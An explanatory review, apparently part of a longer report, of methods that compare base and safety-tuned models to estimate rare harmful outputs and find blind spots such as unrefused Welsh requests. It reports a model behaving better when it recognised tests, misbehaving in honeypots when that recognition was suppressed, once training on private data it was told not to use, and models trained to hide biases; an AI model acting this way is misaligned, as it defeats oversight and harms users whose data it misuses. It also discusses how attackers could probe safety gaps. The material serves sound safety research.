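In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) tested harmful requests on Qwen 3 4B and a less safe copy whose refusal direction had been removed. From a standard set of 200 requests, they kept those that the original model refused 100 times in a row, then tried to predict which ones it would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. They measured compliance at points between the two models and extended the trend, which worked as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times as many answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses unsafe versions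 of a model, and reports matching direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

A reader commenting on the post by Pernice and Aranguri pointed out that the estimate can be falsely low. Suppose that the original model insults a user with the word "buffoon" once in 100,000 answers and "numbskull" once in a million, while the less safe copy uses only "numbskull". Moving towards the copy makes only "numbskull" more common, so the trend would put the rate of insults at one in a million, about a tenth of the true rate. Reichherzer and colleagues saw a related problem in their longer programs when they estimated rates by reweighting the sampled failures rather than following the slope. Some estimates were less than 2% of the true rate because the amplified model rarely wrote the relevant failures.

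All of these methods start with a prompt and a definition of failure, so they can measure a failure somebody has already thought of, but they can't find the input regions where failures occur. Forecasts based on a set of test prompts have a similar weakness. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses a method that predicts failures in deployment from the worst scores in a test set. The method usually predicts too many failures, which is the safer error, but this margin is offset when the tests miss a rare kind of input that fails often, such as a blind spot.

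### What does an equal failure rate mean?

Amplification and ALE both depend on a difference between two models, so it is worth asking what follows when there is none. None of these studies tested this as a way to find blind spots, but the formulas suggest an answer. If safety training had no effect on a prompt, the base and tuned models give every token the same probability and must fail equally often. A developer could therefore compute

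effect of training = log( base failure rate / tuned failure rate )

A value near zero would be a sign that training had not taken hold. These numbers are invented:

| Request for a forged prescription | Base | Tuned | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| In English | 40% | 0.4% | 4.6 |
| In Welsh | 40% | 38% | 0.05 |
| In a language the model writes badly | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0 |

The Welsh request is a likely blind spot. Training also had no effect in the third row, but the model rarely gives useful help there, so the developer has less reason to worry. The developer therefore needs to consider the ratio together with the tuned model's failure rate.

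If the base and fine-tuned models give harmful answers at the same rate, this suggests that safety training left the behavior unchanged, but doesn't prove it, because training might remove one kind of harmful answer and add another. A low KL divergence between the two models throughout the reply would strengthen the evidence.

Small samples can mislead as well. With 100 answers from each model and failure rates around 40%, the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 1,000 answers each, the margin is about 4 points.

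Testers would not need ALE to detect the most dangerous blind spots, because if the tuned model fails 38% of the time, ten ordinary answers will almost certainly include a failure. The difficult part is thinking to try the Welsh request.

### Searching without a list of failures

Two methods from 2026 search for changes between models without a prior hypothesis about what changed. Both use the models' token probabilities and don't need activations.

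*Diff Mining* runs both models over the first 30 tokens of about 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position, it records the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most, then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists. It found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens, including when the fine-tuning data contained twice as much ordinary text as text on the target topic. An AI agent that could question both models also identified the topic better when it had the ranked list.

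In a harder test, researchers used the method to compare a 70-billion-weight Llama model with a version trained to have 52 odd biases and then to hide them. The resulting list contained words related to at least a third of the biases, such as "chocolate" for a bias towards adding chocolate to recipes. But the researchers already knew all 52 biases when they matched words to them. An auditor who didn't might learn little from words such as "math" or "Tech".

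The choice of text also mattered. A bias about colour words in Spanish answers showed up only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text. A developer using English web pages could easily miss a change that affects only Welsh.

In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) apply the amplification formula with α = 1 to nearly empty openings, such as the single word "The". Their method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing, aims to recover facts that a model memorised during narrow fine-tuning. They tested it on 20 models, each trained on false facts about one of five subjects. It recovered several exact details, such as names and numbers, from 16 of the models. It took an average of 17 seconds per model, about 170 times faster than the Activation Difference Lens, which usually identified only the general subject.

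The method also recovered a name that nobody had meant to teach. Dr. Elena Rodriguez, a fictional expert, appeared in the outputs for all five subjects because the language model that wrote the training documents had kept reusing her name.

These results confirm that a comparison can reveal what training added, sometimes in great detail, but they don't help find what it left out. Neither method can identify Welsh requests as something safety training left out, because an omission doesn't raise any token's logit.

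### Can the answers alone do as well?

Some comparisons use only the models' written answers, including both of the methods that Kempf and colleagues found about equally good. Those methods used answers to 1,000 prompts from real chats. The one based on sparse autoencoders extracted features by running the answers through a separate model, so their similar performance doesn't show that access to the compared models' own activations is useless.

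In one test, the researchers compared Gemma 2 9B with a copy trained to assume that the user is female. Neither method found the assumption, because it never appeared in the answers to those prompts. The researchers think access to the model's internals might have revealed it.

In 2026, Google DeepMind gave an AI agent more freedom to search for differences between two models. Its "diffing agent" writes its own prompts, compares both models' answers and tests its ideas for up to ten rounds before it reports a difference. The team ran the agent from 50 starting points for each pair of models. In one comparison of Gemini models, the agent reported that the newer model sometimes complied with potentially unsafe requests that the older one always refused.

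The team also gave models hidden instructions that applied only to certain prompts, such as those under 30 words. When the resulting changes were subtle, an agent comparing two models by their text alone almost always did better than one that could question only the changed model.

However, the agent was much better at identifying a changed behaviour than at finding the inputs that triggered it. Adapters trained to describe a model's weight changes had the same weakness.

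The agent also failed to find the assumption about users' gender in the Gemma copy. Instead, it correctly reported that the copy gave shorter, plainer answers. Google DeepMind attributes this to the test model, whose training had caused side effects more obvious than the intended behaviour. A real safety-tuned model also differs from its base in many obvious ways, so an agent could easily spend its time on those.

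### Where access to activations has helped

Comparing models was most clearly useful in the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic compared sparse autoencoder features in an early snapshot and the final model, and found that several had become more active on test scenarios, including one that represented fake or suspicious content. Researchers then suppressed these features, along with other directions related to being tested, and watched what the model did.

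The unmodified model misbehaved in none of 100 honeypots. Suppressing some of the directions raised the rate of misbehaviour to as much as 8–9%, while suppressing ten random features of the same size had no such effect. In longer simulated audits, suppressing the feature for suspicious content made several kinds of misbehaviour more common. In one example, the model trained a system on private user data that it had been told not to use.

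The model mentioned that it was being tested in over 80% of honeypots, but its written answers could not show that this recognition was preventing some of the misbehaviour. Comparing activations identified one of the features responsible, and the suppression experiment confirmed its effect.

Elsewhere, much of the benefit seems to come from token probabilities. The Activation Difference Lens clearly beat agents that only asked questions, but *Diff Mining* and Contrastive Decoding Diffing then both beat the lens without using activations. Comparing with the earlier model also mattered. When Brzozowski and colleagues removed the earlier model from their formula, the average score for the largest model, Qwen3-32B, was 1.82 out of 5. With the earlier model included, Qwen3-32B scored at least 3 on four of the five subjects.

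None of these experiments tested whether auditors with access to activations or weights find a real blind spot sooner than auditors who see only the model's answers.

### Who gains more, developers or attackers?

What each side can compare depends mainly on what the developer has released.

| Information | Developer | Outsider, open base and tuned models | Outsider, closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
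| Answers from two released versions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answers from the base model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full next-token probabilities | Yes | Yes | Usually no |
| Weights and activations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checkpoints from each training stage | Yes | For a few models | No |
| Post-training data | Yes | For a few models | No |

Developers of closed models have a large advantage. They can search the training data for Welsh instead of inferring its absence from the weights, then test whether refusals carried over to Welsh anyway. They may also have a better model to compare against than the base. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) describes testing several "helpful-only" snapshots, which had no harmlessness training. Subtracting such a snapshot from the final model would come much closer to isolating the effect of safety training than subtracting the base.

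An attacker who can only send prompts to a closed model has no base model to compare it with. Comparing two released versions can show where the newer one refuses less, but not where safety training had no effect on either.

Anyone can run the same comparison on open-weight models, but it gives attackers little they don't already have. The base model often answers harmful requests, and a short fine-tuning run can remove most of the tuned model's refusals. Reichherzer and colleagues make a similar point about ALE, which works only for someone who already has the less safe model.

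The greater danger is that a gap found in an open model may also exist in a closed one, as weaknesses in low-resource languages did. An attacker could use open models to decide what to try on closed ones, so developers of closed models have good reason to study open models before attackers do.

Comparing models lets developers run more sensitive tests with fewer resources, but attackers still have the easier task. They need only one request that works, while a developer has to find as many gaps as possible across every language, format and topic.

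### Cost and false alarms

Most of these comparisons take very little compute relative to training a model. *Diff Mining* examines about 30,000 token positions, and Contrastive Decoding Diffing generates 50 short texts. Amplified sampling runs two models at every token, so each answer takes roughly twice as much compute, but finding a failure still takes far less compute overall if amplification makes it a hundred times more common.

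Checking the results is likely to take more effort. When Google DeepMind compared a model with itself, its agent seldom reported a difference, so false positives seem manageable. Real but unimportant differences are harder to avoid. For example, the agents found that one model added emojis to enthusiastic writing and another kept naming its heroes Elias Thorne. A developer would have to sort through many such findings to find one about safety.

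Amplification adds a different kind of false alarm, because an amplified model can do things that the real model almost never does. A developer can confirm a suspected failure by sampling the real model, or estimate its rate with ALE if the failure is too rare to observe. Reichherzer and colleagues also reversed the direction of the path to apply the method to fine-tuning that made failures more common, so developers could use it to investigate harmful side effects as well as suppressed failures.

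### Can a developer close a gap after finding it?

Further training has largely closed several gaps, such as the unsafe answers in Slovenian and the weakness to forced openings in Llama 2 7B, which was addressed with targeted completion and simpler methods. It can also cause new problems. Olmo 3 7B, for example, became less safe in Amharic after further training.

Tests can also make a repair look more effective than it is. The results from Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that some good behaviour in tests depends on the model recognising that it is being tested. If a developer trains on the requests that exposed a gap and then tests on similar ones, the model may behave well partly because the test requests look familiar. New requests, written in a different style by people who did not see the training examples, would be a better check.

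Even a good set of requests may not show whether the repair worked if failures are rare. In the example with the secret codes, 2,000 answers from each version of Qwen3-8B typically contained no failures, so a developer could not tell whether fine-tuning had helped. It took a few hundred thousand answers to confirm that it had. ALE came much closer to making this check practical, but the developer had to know which prompt to test.
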